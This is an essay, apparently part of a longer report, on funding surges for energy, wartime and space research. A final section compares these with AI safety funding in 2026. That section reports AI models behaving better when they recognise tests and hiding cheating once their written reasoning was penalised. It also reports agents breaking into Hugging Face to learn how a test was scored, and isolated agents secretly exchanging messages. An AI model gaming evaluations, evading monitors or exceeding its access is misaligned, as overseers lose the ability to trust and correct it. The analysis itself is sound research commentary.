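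At that elasticity, even a three-quarters fall in energy prices would reduce patenting by only 38 per cent. Federal research spending fell by 77 per cent, so public money added to the swing in energy research instead of offsetting it. The Department of Energy's *How DOE's Fossil Energy R&D Program Has Made a Difference* reports that private spending on energy research also fell, by more than 30 per cent after the early 1980s, and attributes part of the decline to deregulation and cost-cutting.

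Popp also found diminishing returns within each field. Later inventors were less likely to cite newer energy patents than older ones, even after he adjusted for the number of patents that could have cited them. This suggests that each new patent gave other inventors less to build on, as if φ in the research production function were low. A rush of research can use up the easier ideas in a field, so some decline after 1980 would probably have happened even if prices and budgets had stayed high. Cutting budgets at that point may save money on low-return research, if managers can tell which projects to stop.

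### What a collapse destroys

Federal spending on efficiency research fell from $484 million in 1980 to $213 million in 1982, in 1999 dollars. It was down to $146 million in 1989, then rose to $547 million by 2000. Diminishing returns alone make such swings only slightly wasteful. If discoveries rise with the square root of annual spending (λ = 0.5), spending the same total evenly over 1978–2000 would have produced only about 2 per cent more of them. This calculation assumes that a laboratory can shrink and grow again without losing anything, which is rarely true.

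Trained people are the hardest part of a research programme to replace. A student who began a six-year doctorate in energy efficiency in 1978 would have finished after the budget had fallen by more than half from its peak. Valdivia and Clark argue in *The politics of federal R&D* that researchers who leave a competitive field find it very hard to return, and that laboratories are difficult to convert to other uses. Students also turn away from a field when its jobs disappear. Enrolment in petroleum engineering at US universities fell by more than four-fifths between the early 1980s and the 1990s, although this was caused by the collapse of the oil industry rather than of research grants.

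Stopping a trial early also wastes the money already spent on it. In May 1982 Exxon abandoned its half-built Colony shale oil plant in Colorado, and more than 2,000 people lost their jobs. Exxon may have been right to stop, given the oil prices it then expected. But nobody can learn from a half-built plant how much its fuel would cost or how reliably it would run, and the engineers who know the reasons for each design choice soon take other jobs.

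### Steady growth or a short surge

Valdivia and Clark studied US research budgets from 1976 to 2015 for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They conclude that after a sudden increase, an agency's budget tends to return to its earlier trend, and they advise agencies to seek steady growth instead. Their main examples are Apollo and the doubling of the NIH budget.

Their statistical evidence is weaker than their examples. They calculated the kurtosis of yearly budget changes, a measure of how often extreme values occur. A high kurtosis normally means more extreme values than a normal distribution would have, but they took it as a sign that large jumps are rare. The Department of Energy's value was 6.3, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, which fits a budget that usually changes little but occasionally jumps.

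Some funding surges last, as in cancer and HIV research, where patients and their families campaign for the money. Few voters feel as strongly about energy research once petrol is cheap.

In other surges, such as the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project, funding could stop because the work was finished. Apollo's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing. Steady funding growth would have delayed results that the sponsors wanted quickly. Each of these surges had a goal that researchers could reach before political support ran out, and people were ready to use the result.

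Energy research had neither advantage. Its best results needed decades of further work and depended on buyers whose interest rose and fell with the oil price. Valdivia and Clark's advice is sound for such a problem, but supporters cannot always get steady growth. If a crisis brings a large sum, they could try to spread it over many years. Even a law may not protect the money for long. The act that created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation stated that the corporation would close "in no event" before September 1992, but it closed more than six years earlier.

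## What outlasts a surge: the US wartime research office and the space race

Congress closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation early because politicians had lost interest in it. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, which organised American civilian research during the Second World War, was also short-lived, but it closed because the war was over. Twenty-five years later, the places it had funded most heavily were still increasing their lead over others in new patents. Economists have studied this long-run effect, and a similar one from the space race, to find out what lasts after a surge of funding ends.

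### A new way to pay for research

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran a private research institution in Washington, took a one-page proposal to President Roosevelt. He and several senior scientists expected the United States to enter the war and thought its weapons were badly out of date. Roosevelt approved the proposal at once and formally created the National Defense Research Committee on 27 June. It had eight members and no other staff. A year later he expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which could also develop weapons and pay for medical research.

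The office spent $6.2 million in the fiscal year 1940–41, $39.6 million the next year and $142.5 million in 1942–43, a 23-fold rise in two years. Its total spending of $536 million equals more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. In their history of the office, Gross and Sampat estimate that this was ten to a hundred times what the government had previously invested in research.

Before the war the federal government paid for very little research outside agriculture, and many academics distrusted public money. Bush's committee decided at its first meeting to hire universities and companies instead of building its own laboratories. A typical contract described the problem in general terms and left the method to the researchers. It ran for about six months, with an understanding that the office would renew it if the work went well. Researchers usually started on a letter of intent, weeks or months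 before anyone signed the contract.

The office also paid overheads, such as buildings and administration. Later research agencies kept this practice, which is now in dispute. In early 2025 the Trump administration tried to cap such payments for medical research, according to Harvard Gazette's *U.S. innovation ecosystem is envy of world* (2025).

Patents were harder to settle. The first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention. Several companies refused to sign because they would be lending their best people at cost and might lose the rights to inventions close to their own products. The office then let most companies patent what they invented in exchange for a free licence for military use. It kept the stricter terms for the large university laboratories that it had mostly paid to create.

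Late in the war the office had 19 divisions for weapons and instruments and six for medicine, each responsible for a group of related problems. Military liaison officers told the researchers what the forces needed and helped to arrange field tests. Bush later wrote that most of the worthwhile programmes began when specialists met officers who knew the problem at first hand. But liaison officers changed often, and divisions fought over projects. The office also had to send scientists to the front, because soldiers sometimes misused new equipment or gave up on it after early failures.

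### Scientists who were already trained

By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, the office's projects had involved 78 per cent of the country's top physicists and 52 per cent of its top chemists. The office redirected scientists whom universities and companies had trained for other purposes; no government could have trained so many people in 16 months.

Myers found that peacetime funders have to offer much more money to draw scientists into unfamiliar subjects. The wartime office did not need to pay this premium, because nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in the forces and the office helped its researchers defer their military service. The main loss from moving them was the research they would otherwise have done, which the $536 million does not include.

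Scientists were scarcer than money, so the office had to choose what they worked on. Bush's first condition was that a project help win the current war, which put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets. The office also favoured institutions that could start immediately. Ten universities received 62 per cent of its research money, with 23 per cent going to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) alone.

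### Radar, penicillin and malaria drugs

Radar locates aircraft and ships by bouncing radio waves off them. Physicists understood the principle before the war, but they could not produce strong enough signals at the very short wavelengths that would make a set small and precise. In the autumn of 1940 a British mission brought the United States the cavity magnetron, a device that generates powerful microwaves. Bush's committee set up a central laboratory at MIT and called it the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose. It opened that November with about 20 scientists, months before MIT had a final contract, and grew to nearly 4,000 people.

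A change to one part of a radar set affects the others, so it is hard to divide the work among distant teams. The committee decided that splitting up the laboratory would make it less efficient. The researchers mostly improved one version after another instead of developing competing designs. Manufacturers sent engineers to the laboratory to learn about each new set, and the researchers followed the set into the factory. By 1945 the armed forces had bought more than $3 billion of radar. The laboratory's research had cost about $100 million, or roughly 3 per cent of that amount.

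Penicillin needed less research and more manufacturing. Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing. Ten years later, a team at Oxford purified the active substance but could not make enough to test it in people. Howard Florey, one of the team's leaders, went to the United States for help in 1941. The office's medical committee supported both growing the mould in large quantities and making penicillin from simpler chemicals.

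For the natural drug, the committee acted mainly as a broker. It persuaded reluctant companies to take part, passed information between them and obtained waivers from competition law so they could cooperate. The companies paid for their own work. The committee distributed the scarce early supply to hospitals, which sent back detailed reports on more than 10,000 patients. Monthly production rose from about 40 million units in 1942, enough to treat about 40 people, to nearly 650 billion by June 1945, enough for about 650,000 people. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1.

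Artificial penicillin proved much harder to make than chemists had promised, and the office ended the work once the natural drug was plentiful. The attempt may have delayed the natural drug, because companies hesitated to build plants that a cheap artificial version would make worthless. Nelson's model of parallel approaches leaves out this way that one approach can discourage investment in another. The Manhattan Project avoided the problem because the government paid for all the rival factories.

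The search for malaria drugs was more scattered. Quinine, the usual treatment, came mostly from Java, which Japan seized in 1942. Chemists could not reliably predict which compounds could replace it, so laboratories across the country tested more than 14,000 in animals and 80 in people. Some of the office's medical trials used prisoners and patients in institutions, which ethics rules would now forbid. Many companies supplied their compounds in confidence without ever signing a contract. The office collected and checked the results, then circulated them so laboratories could build on each other's work.

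The search for malaria drugs helped the war effort mainly by improving the evidence on an old drug. The best new drug, chloroquine, came too late for the war, though it later became the standard treatment. Soldiers took atabrine, a German drug sold before the war, which many of them disliked because it upset their stomachs and discoloured their skin. In 1943 researchers established that it was safe and effective, and General Douglas MacArthur in effect ordered his troops to take it. Malaria cases had fallen sharply by 1944.

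### Did the funded places keep inventing?

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used the office's 2,254 contracts to test whether its effects lasted. They divided American patents from 1930 to 1970 into technology clusters, each pairing one county with one technology. They measured a cluster's exposure as the share of its patents from 1941 to 1948 that came from research the office funded. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of MIT, that share was 45.5 per cent for communications patents.

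They then estimated how patenting varied with exposure in each year:

log(patents) = β × log(exposure) + cluster effect + year effect

The cluster effect accounts for lasting differences in patenting between places, and the year effect accounts for national ups and downs. For each year, β measures how strongly exposure is related to patenting compared with 1930. It stayed close to zero until 1940, rose during the war, dipped when the contracts ended and then climbed until at least 1970. If the office had simply picked clusters that were already growing faster, β would have risen during the 1930s.

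| Comparison | Difference in patents |
|---|---|
| Most exposed clusters and clusters with no exposure | 40–50% more a year by 1970 |
| United States and foreign patent offices (Britain and France), in the most heavily funded technologies | Grew over 50% more in the United States after the war |
| American and foreign inventors at the US patent office, in the same group of technologies | Grew nearly 80% more among Americans |

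Gross and Sampat also report that doubling the exposure was associated with 30 per cent more patents by 1970. This is probably a little too high, because in their tables they treat β itself as the percentage gain from a doubling. If β is 0.3, doubling the exposure multiplies patents by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, a gain of 23 per cent.

Middlesex County is an extreme example of the pattern. Its communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then fell back to their prewar level. By 1965 they had risen again to more than ten times that level, and the area around Boston had become a centre of the electronics industry.

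### Why the growth continued

Patents that cited the office's patents account for almost none of the growth, so it did not come mainly from inventors building on wartime inventions. Most of the growth also came from companies and institutions that had not worked for the office. Continued government funding does not explain it either, because exposure had a similar effect in clusters that received little public money after the war.

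Gross and Sampat conclude that the wartime work brought together enough skilled people, companies and laboratories to attract others. New companies started in the exposed clusters, and existing ones moved research there. The largest patent holder's share of a cluster's patents fell as more organisations joined in. By 1980, counties with wartime patents relevant to a branch of the electrical industry employed roughly 90 per cent more people in that branch than counties without them. The employment result is less secure because Gross and Sampat had no prewar employment figures for comparison.

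The whole effect came from counties that had been among the top 5 per cent for patents in the 1930s, and it was about twice as large in places with a leading university. The surge strengthened research centres that were already strong, but there is no sign that it created new ones where little research had been done before.

### Growth or relocation

Some of the growth might have happened without the office. Most of the effect is in electrical technology and electronics, which were about to expand anyway, and the basic equation controls for national trends in patenting as a whole but not in each technology. However, when Gross and Sampat looked only at those fields, exposure still raised patenting by about 40 per cent by 1970. The office also chose projects for their military value, with little thought for their commercial future. A general boom in electronics is therefore unlikely to explain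 the whole result.

A harder problem is that a gain relative to other places may include work that those places lost. Suppose two clusters each produce 100 patents a year, and only one receives wartime contracts. If inventors then move to the funded cluster, it may produce 120 patents and the other 80. The funded cluster now produces 50 per cent more than the other, but the total is still 200. The gap would also be 50 per cent if the funded cluster had grown to 150 and the other had stayed at 100, so comparing clusters cannot distinguish a real gain of 50 patents from a shift of inventors between places.

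Gross and Sampat acknowledge this and found that patenting declined after the war in clusters with low exposure, which suggests that some research did move. Their comparison with foreign countries helps, because a move from one American county to another leaves the national total unchanged. But American inventors could also have moved into electronics from other technologies. The evidence that the surge changed where and what Americans invented is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made them invent more overall.

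The method can also miss large benefits. Penicillin saved lives in every county, whether or not anyone there had a wartime contract, so comparing counties does not capture this benefit of the office's work.

### The growth of medical research

The medical committee spent only about $25 million, roughly a twentieth of the office's total. In *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, Gross and Sampat (2025) used all of the committee's contracts to study what followed. They found that its results during the war were mixed, as the malaria and penicillin programmes suggest, but that the subjects it had supported grew quickly afterwards, especially new ones. They also report that the programme encouraged drug companies to base their search for new medicines on modern science, and contributed to new drugs and changes in medical practice.

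NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* points out that American funders of medical research usually let scientists choose their own topics. The wartime committee is an informative exception because it chose problems that mattered to the military, and the work still proved useful to civilian medicine.

It is harder to say how much of the later growth the wartime money caused. The National Institutes of Health took over the committee's remaining projects, and its outside grants rose from just over $4 million in 1947 to more than $100 million in 1957. Some subjects may have grown because this much larger source of money continued to support them. But the wartime programme deserves some credit for that funding, since it had shown that the government could pay outside scientists to do medical research.

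### What the space race did for manufacturing

The space race is a good test of whether the wartime result was typical, because it was also a large burst of applied research with a government customer. Apollo alone cost more than ten times as much as the wartime office, after adjusting for inflation. The effect of this spending is hard to isolate because NASA gave contracts to capable companies that might have grown anyway.

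Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, dealt with this by using the rivalry with the Soviet Union to find places that gained from the space race for reasons unrelated to their own prospects. According to the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), they used declassified CIA documents to identify which industries in which counties had specialised in space-related technology before the race began. These industries received a windfall when Soviet successes pushed the United States to respond. Kantor and Whalley compared those industries' growth with that of others between 1947 and 1992.

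In space-related industries, research by NASA's contractors increased employment, investment in buildings and machines, and value added (the value of a company's output minus what it buys from other companies). Workers moved towards the funded places, but too few to make the national effect differ much from the local one, so the gains did not simply come at the expense of other places. *Moonshot* therefore goes further than *America, Jump-Started* on relocation.

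The gains were modest, though. A working version, Kantor and Whalley (2023), concluded that they were about as large as the gains from government spending on things other than research. If that is right, NASA's contracts helped manufacturers mostly as any large government order would have, and the new knowledge added little. In a Florida State University release (2026), Kantor says the geopolitical benefits were real but the economic ones were much narrower than people often assume. The conclusion has also become more cautious. Gross and Sampat described an early draft as finding a large effect on output per dollar spent.

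Both research teams find that a temporary surge can change local industry for decades, that workers or companies move towards the money, and that the gains are concentrated in the technologies the government chose. They differ most on the size of the effect, partly because they measure different things, and a 50 per cent difference in patents may correspond to a much smaller difference in output.

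The wartime office also spent its money at a time when the federal government funded almost no research outside agriculture, and much of that money went to radar and electronics, which had many civilian uses. By the 1960s the government was already funding a great deal of research, and Moon rockets had few other uses. Diminishing returns could explain this pattern, but two cases are too few to confirm it.

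A modest effect on manufacturing is also compatible with the high returns that Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate for public research, even with NASA's budgets included. They measured productivity across the whole economy, while *Moonshot* covers manufacturing. If a better computer chip helps companies everywhere, including those far from any NASA contractor, a study that compares places will miss much of the benefit.

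### Applying the wartime model today

Bush warned in 1945 against carrying wartime methods over into peacetime. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), Sampat said that he and Gross had tried not to generalise too far from such an unusual event. But they think the wartime effort shows that research aimed at specific problems can have lasting economic effects, whereas Bush had argued mainly for basic science.

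Their first reservation is that research has changed. The office worked with 461 contractors, while the United States now has nearly 300 research universities and thousands of companies that can do such work. Knowledge and skilled people also move between countries more easily, so a new surge might do less for the places that pay for it. Since the war, governments have often tried to create regional technology centres, and many have disappointed their sponsors.

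The office also had advantages that are hard to reproduce. Its budget was effectively unlimited, it had few rules to follow, and Bush could go directly to the President. It had many problems to solve but essentially one kind of customer, the armed forces of the United States and its allies. Research on climate change, by contrast, has to satisfy millions of private buyers with different needs, many of whom already own equipment they do not want to replace. Gross and Sampat think the model suits sudden emergencies better, and they would have liked a similar office to direct the wider research response to COVID-19.

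During the war, Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia complained that the office gave too much to large companies and a few elite universities. He wanted peacetime funding to reach more places, while Bush thought it should go to the best scientists, wherever they were. Gross and Sampat find that Kilgore was right to worry, because the wartime contracts widened the gap between the leading research centres and the rest of the country. They cannot say whether spreading the money more widely would have slowed the war effort. Other economists argue that spreading it in peacetime would be worth some loss of efficiency, since more regions would then have a reason to support research budgets.

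## How AI safety research compares on these conditions

AI safety research, which aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, may be at the start of its own funding surge. Much of it concerns alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. Like American science in 1940, the field is small compared with the sums on offer. But this time private donors are supplying much of the money, and the largest sum under discussion may never arrive.

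### The money arriving now

In July 2026, Resolution, a non-profit that had started work a month earlier, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a foundation funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160M commitment* (2026), the foundation's head, Alexander Berger, calls it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well it recruits and how much computing power it needs.

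In September, Canada and Germany announced money for LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. LawZero (2026) puts the amount at "up to" C$300 million, though BetaKit omits the "up to". At 0.7 US dollars to the Canadian dollar, the full sum would be about US$210 million, or six times the US$35 million that LawZero had raised earlier, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*.

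Other recent commitments are smaller. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says the government's Alignment Project has £27 million and has announced its first 60 grants. Funders have committed over $30 million to FAR.AI, another research non-profit (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

The much larger figure is a forecast in Smith's (2026) interview with Berger, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. If Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, their founders, staff and associated foundations could hold an estimated $370 billion for charity. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to roughly $40 billion.

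| Source of money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving to Resolution, base grant | $108 million | Committed |
| Coefficient Giving to Resolution, remainder | $52 million | Conditional on hiring and computing needs |
| Canada and Germany to LawZero | Up to C$300 million | Announced as a maximum |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Committed, first grants announced |
| Several funders to FAR.AI | Over $30 million | Committed in 2025 |
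| Donors enriched by AI share listings | About $40 billion a year, all causes | Forecast |

Nobody knows how much of the $40 billion would go to AI safety. Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would come to depend on those companies' market value. If their shares fell, funding for that scrutiny could fall too, much as US energy research shrank when oil became cheap.

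### A known principle or a missing theory

By 1940 physicists knew that a chain reaction was possible in principle. AI researchers disagree about whether they have anything comparable for alignment. The best candidate is training on human judgements, in which people compare a model's answers and the training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Today's chatbots follow instructions largely because of this method and its variants.

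Optimists think most of the remaining work is refining such methods. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic described this as one of three possibilities. In the second, avoiding disaster takes much more research, and in the third, nobody can make very advanced AI safe. Anthropic did not claim to know which was true.

The disagreement is about what happens when people can no longer judge a model's work. If a model writes a program too complex for its human raters to check, training rewards programs that look right, including some that are wrong. Optimists expect other AI models to help people check such programs. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compare the field to alchemy because developers produce capable models without understanding how they work inside. They expect current methods to fail when a model is too powerful for anyone to correct the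 mistake.

The new grants fund work based on different answers. Resolution wants to develop mathematical theory alongside careful experiments, and says that finding out why alignment is hard would also be useful. *The Sweet Lesson* argues that such theory has become more practical because researchers now know roughly what kind of system advanced AI is likely to be, so they can study where current training methods lead instead of starting from an imagined ideal.

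LawZero questions the design of current systems and is developing "Scientist AI", which would give answers based on evidence without pursuing goals of its own. If the most capable AI has to be built this way to be safe, many of today's alignment methods are only a stopgap. LawZero still has to show that its system can compete with the ones companies already sell.

The closest historical case is the War on Cancer. In 1971 doctors could cure some patients without knowing what had gone wrong in their cells, and AI developers can now correct a good deal of bad behaviour without knowing what caused it. The main difference is that AI researchers can experiment faster. They can copy a model, read every number inside it and repeat a test within days, whereas cancer biologists had to wait years for ways to read genes. AI researchers might therefore find the missing theory sooner, but they do not yet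 know what most of those numbers do. AI safety meets the readiness condition only partly at best, which is a good reason to fund several approaches.

### What the tests can show

Developers release most major models with a "system card" that reports how the model performed in safety tests. Some tests measure ability, for instance whether the model can break into a computer network. Others put the model in a staged situation, such as one where lying would help it finish a task, and measure how often it misbehaves.

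Bad results in AI safety tests are more informative than good ones. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. At 10 million conversations a day, that would mean up to 30,000 failures a day. This limit holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

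The second assumption is becoming harder to defend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of the situations it treats as real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 1 per cent. If further training raises recognition to 98 per cent, the measured rate drops to 0.1 per cent, although the model is no safer.

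In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In tests, one model's rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also wrote more often that they were probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this belief reduced covert actions. The training may therefore have worked, but by less than the measured drop.

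Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reports that the model voiced suspicion of being tested in about 13 per cent of conversations with an automated tester. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to that suspicion, misbehaviour became more common in some tests. Suppressing these signals offers a partial check on the problem, but only for developers who can find the right ones. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes a preliminary check by Apollo Research, an outside testing group. Apollo found no new serious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments.

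AI systems can also target the tests used to evaluate them. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a research group that investigated the attack, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

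These tests resemble the CD4 count, an unreliable early measure of whether AIDS drugs worked. HIV researchers could check its replacement, viral load, against deaths in large trials. AI researchers cannot easily do the same, because the most important outcome is a disaster they hope never to observe. The main difference from a blood count is that a model's behaviour can change because someone is measuring it. Existing AI safety measures can therefore reveal that a model is dangerous but cannot establish that a very capable one is safe.

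### Applicants, mentors and grantmakers

*Industrializing a small field*, an August 2026 essay, repeats a claim that AI safety fellowships reject more than 95 per cent of qualified applicants because they have too few mentors. The best data come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced ones. Its summer 2026 programme had about 100 mentors, and 126 of the 2,203 people who applied received offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. The share of qualified applicants it rejected depends on how "qualified" is defined.

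| Who counts as qualified | Number | Share without an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied | 2,203 | 94% |
| Those whose applications scored well enough to reach mentors | 804 | 84% |
| Those whom mentors invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 76% |
| Those whom mentors ranked | 189 | 33% |

The 95 per cent figure holds only if nearly every applicant was qualified. The last row probably understates the problem, since mentors have little reason to rank many more people than they can take. The middle rows support a weaker claim, that MATS turns away most applicants who look promising, though some may find places elsewhere.

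Programmes also find it hard to tell who will do well. MATS (2026) compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave to fellows in three earlier groups. Application data explained 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in ratings. A coding test that predicted who got in did not predict the ratings at all. Some rejected applicants would therefore probably have done as well as those accepted, but MATS has no ratings for the people it rejected.

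More money would not immediately produce more mentors. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described a shortage of senior researchers, each of whom can supervise only a few newcomers, so organisations prefer to hire people who need little supervision. These are impressions from a small group, and MATS raises money to train researchers, but the mechanism is plausible. If each supervisor can train only one more in three years, the number of supervisors can at most double in that time, however large the budget.

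Funders are short of staff too. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new employee would direct more than $30 million in the first year and possibly more than $100 million. Recruiters have reason to stress the importance of a job, but Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* also describes a worry that donations will arrive faster than anyone can absorb them. A shortage of grantmakers may lead funders to make large grants to a few organisations, because these take less staff time per dollar than many small grants.

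The wartime research office is the closest case because it expanded by redirecting scientists who were already trained. AI safety has large neighbouring fields to recruit from, including machine learning, mathematics and cryptography. But *Industrializing a small field* criticises funders for mostly waiting for applications. It found no public sign that any funder had approached two cryptographers whose work AI verification researchers have adopted, although one could have done so privately.

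The main difference from the war is that AI safety research must compete with AI companies for the same people. Physicists in 1941 had strong patriotic reasons to join the war effort, while AI companies now offer machine learning researchers high pay and shares. Resolution promises salaries well above those at universities and non-profits but will not match the companies' shares. Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. Part of any surge in funding is therefore likely to go to higher pay, as Goolsbee found for earlier federal research. The field has plenty of interested newcomers but too few people to supervise them.

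### Getting companies to use the results

A safety method protects people only if developers build it into the models they release, which they do readily when it also improves the product. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a small OpenAI model trained on human judgements to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size, and the method soon became standard.

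Other methods cost money or make a model less useful. MATS Research explains that engineers have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. They can study these trade-offs properly only inside AI companies, which usually fill such jobs from their existing staff. A grant to an outside laboratory can pay for a new method but not for this work inside the company. A company that delays a release to add a safeguard may also lose customers to a rival.

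Laws put some pressure on AI companies. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic ones. Neither law prescribes an alignment method. Incidents can also persuade companies to act. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a non-profit that had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November, according to Smith. Outside funding meant that independent experts were available when OpenAI wanted them, but OpenAI still decided whether to call them.

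AI safety research depends on private companies to adopt its results, much as energy research after 1973 depended on private buyers. The main difference is that a handful of companies make the most capable AI models, and several employ their own safety researchers. Persuading a few companies should be easier than persuading millions of drivers. But the people harmed by an unsafe model may not be its maker's customers, so the company has too little reason to pay for safety. AI so far has few equivalents of the subsidies and minimum standards that spread efficient refrigerators, so companies quickly adopt safety methods that help sell a product, but it is uncertain whether they will adopt others.

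### When the next model is different

Findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next. UK AISI gives this as a reason for the Alignment Project, warning that today's working methods may fail as systems become more capable and act more independently. The attack on Hugging Face involved a risk that tests of single models could easily miss. METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

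Training can also defeat a safeguard. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues used this written reasoning to catch an OpenAI model cheating on programming tasks, because the model often wrote that it planned to cheat. When the researchers penalised such statements during training, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from several rival companies, call such monitoring useful but fragile, partly because future models may reason in a form that people cannot read.

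The speed of AI development makes the problem worse. If a research project takes two years from grant to publication and companies release a major new model every six months, the published results describe a model four generations old. The delay matters less if the results concern a training method that all the generations share, which is one advantage of the theoretical work that *The Sweet Lesson* recommends.

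Malaria control is the closest comparison. Spraying one insecticide leaves the mosquitoes that can survive it, and penalising visible signs of cheating can likewise leave the cheating that nobody sees. But AI companies have more control over their models than anyone has over how mosquitoes evolve, because they decide how to train each new model and when to release it. They can avoid penalising a model's written reasoning, and they can check whether an old safeguard still works before release. This control helps little unless they are willing to hold back a model when the safeguard fails.

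## Proposals for a rapid expansion of AI safety research and the objections to them

Since 2023, people have proposed expanding AI safety research quickly by funding government laboratories, senior scientists from neighbouring fields, ordinary grants, or AI systems that do the research themselves. Another idea, slowing the development of AI so that safety research has longer to catch up, became prominent in the autumn of 2026.

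### A government project

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, proposed in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) that the government compel the leading AI companies to join a shared project. The companies' leaders would disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules. The government would build secure data centres with no internet connection, where companies would train and test their riskiest models and do safety research together. Outside scientists would get access to large models, and the government would train AI for its own use. Companies could continue low-risk work freely but would have to accept audits of models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, the leading model at the time.

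Despite its name, the project would also advance AI. Hammond wanted the government to train models more powerful than companies could yet afford, including some that might be dangerous, so that researchers could see how they fail years before anyone sold something similar. He thought several billion dollars would be enough, at a time when the highest estimate of GPT-4's training cost was $200 million. Several billion dollars would probably no longer put a government ahead of companies. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate that AI training hardware in the United States was worth about $99 billion by mid-2025. A project that took the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would cost about $122 billion a year.

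### Senior scientists and ordinary grants

*Industrializing a small field* proposes a cheaper approach, based on how Vannevar Bush began the American wartime research effort. Bush personally recruited the presidents of MIT and Harvard, the chairman of Bell Labs' board and a dean at Caltech, who then brought in other scientists. Funders of AI safety would likewise offer money to whole computer science groups and ask what they need to switch to safety research.

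A group leader brings trained staff and students, which would ease the shortage of supervisors. But Bush could appeal to wartime patriotism, while Myers's estimates suggest that peacetime scientists want much more money to move far from their past work.

The British government's Alignment Project shows how much ordinary grants can do. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. The average grant was about £450,000, so funding the other 41 shortlisted projects at that average would have cost roughly £18 million, though some of them presumably had faults that money would not have fixed.

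In February 2026 the UK government said that a second round of the programme was due to open. AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Scientists have little reason to leave an established field for a grant that may not recur.

### Grants for automated research

*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by a member of the testing group Apollo Research, proposes a way around the shortage of people. Funders would spend $1 billion to $50 billion a year on AI safety over the next two or three years, much of it on computing for AI agents. Each grant would grow in stages.

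| Stage | Computing | Staff and other costs | What the researchers must show to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | $3 million | $2 million | Safety results improve as spending rises |
| Expansion | $10 million | $4 million | Results keep improving, with little sign of diminishing returns |
| Full scale | $100 million | $8 million | Results justify spending up to $1 billion |

Releasing money in stages limits the cost of failure. Ten trials, three expansions and one full-scale grant would cost $200 million in total, while ten full-scale grants would cost more than $1 billion.

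The post names monitoring AI agents as one of the most obvious areas for such grants. Apollo is building a product around its monitoring research, so it could benefit from the proposal. The post expresses less confidence in automating theoretical alignment research, where it reports that current models produce few good ideas.

### Anthropic's test of automated researchers

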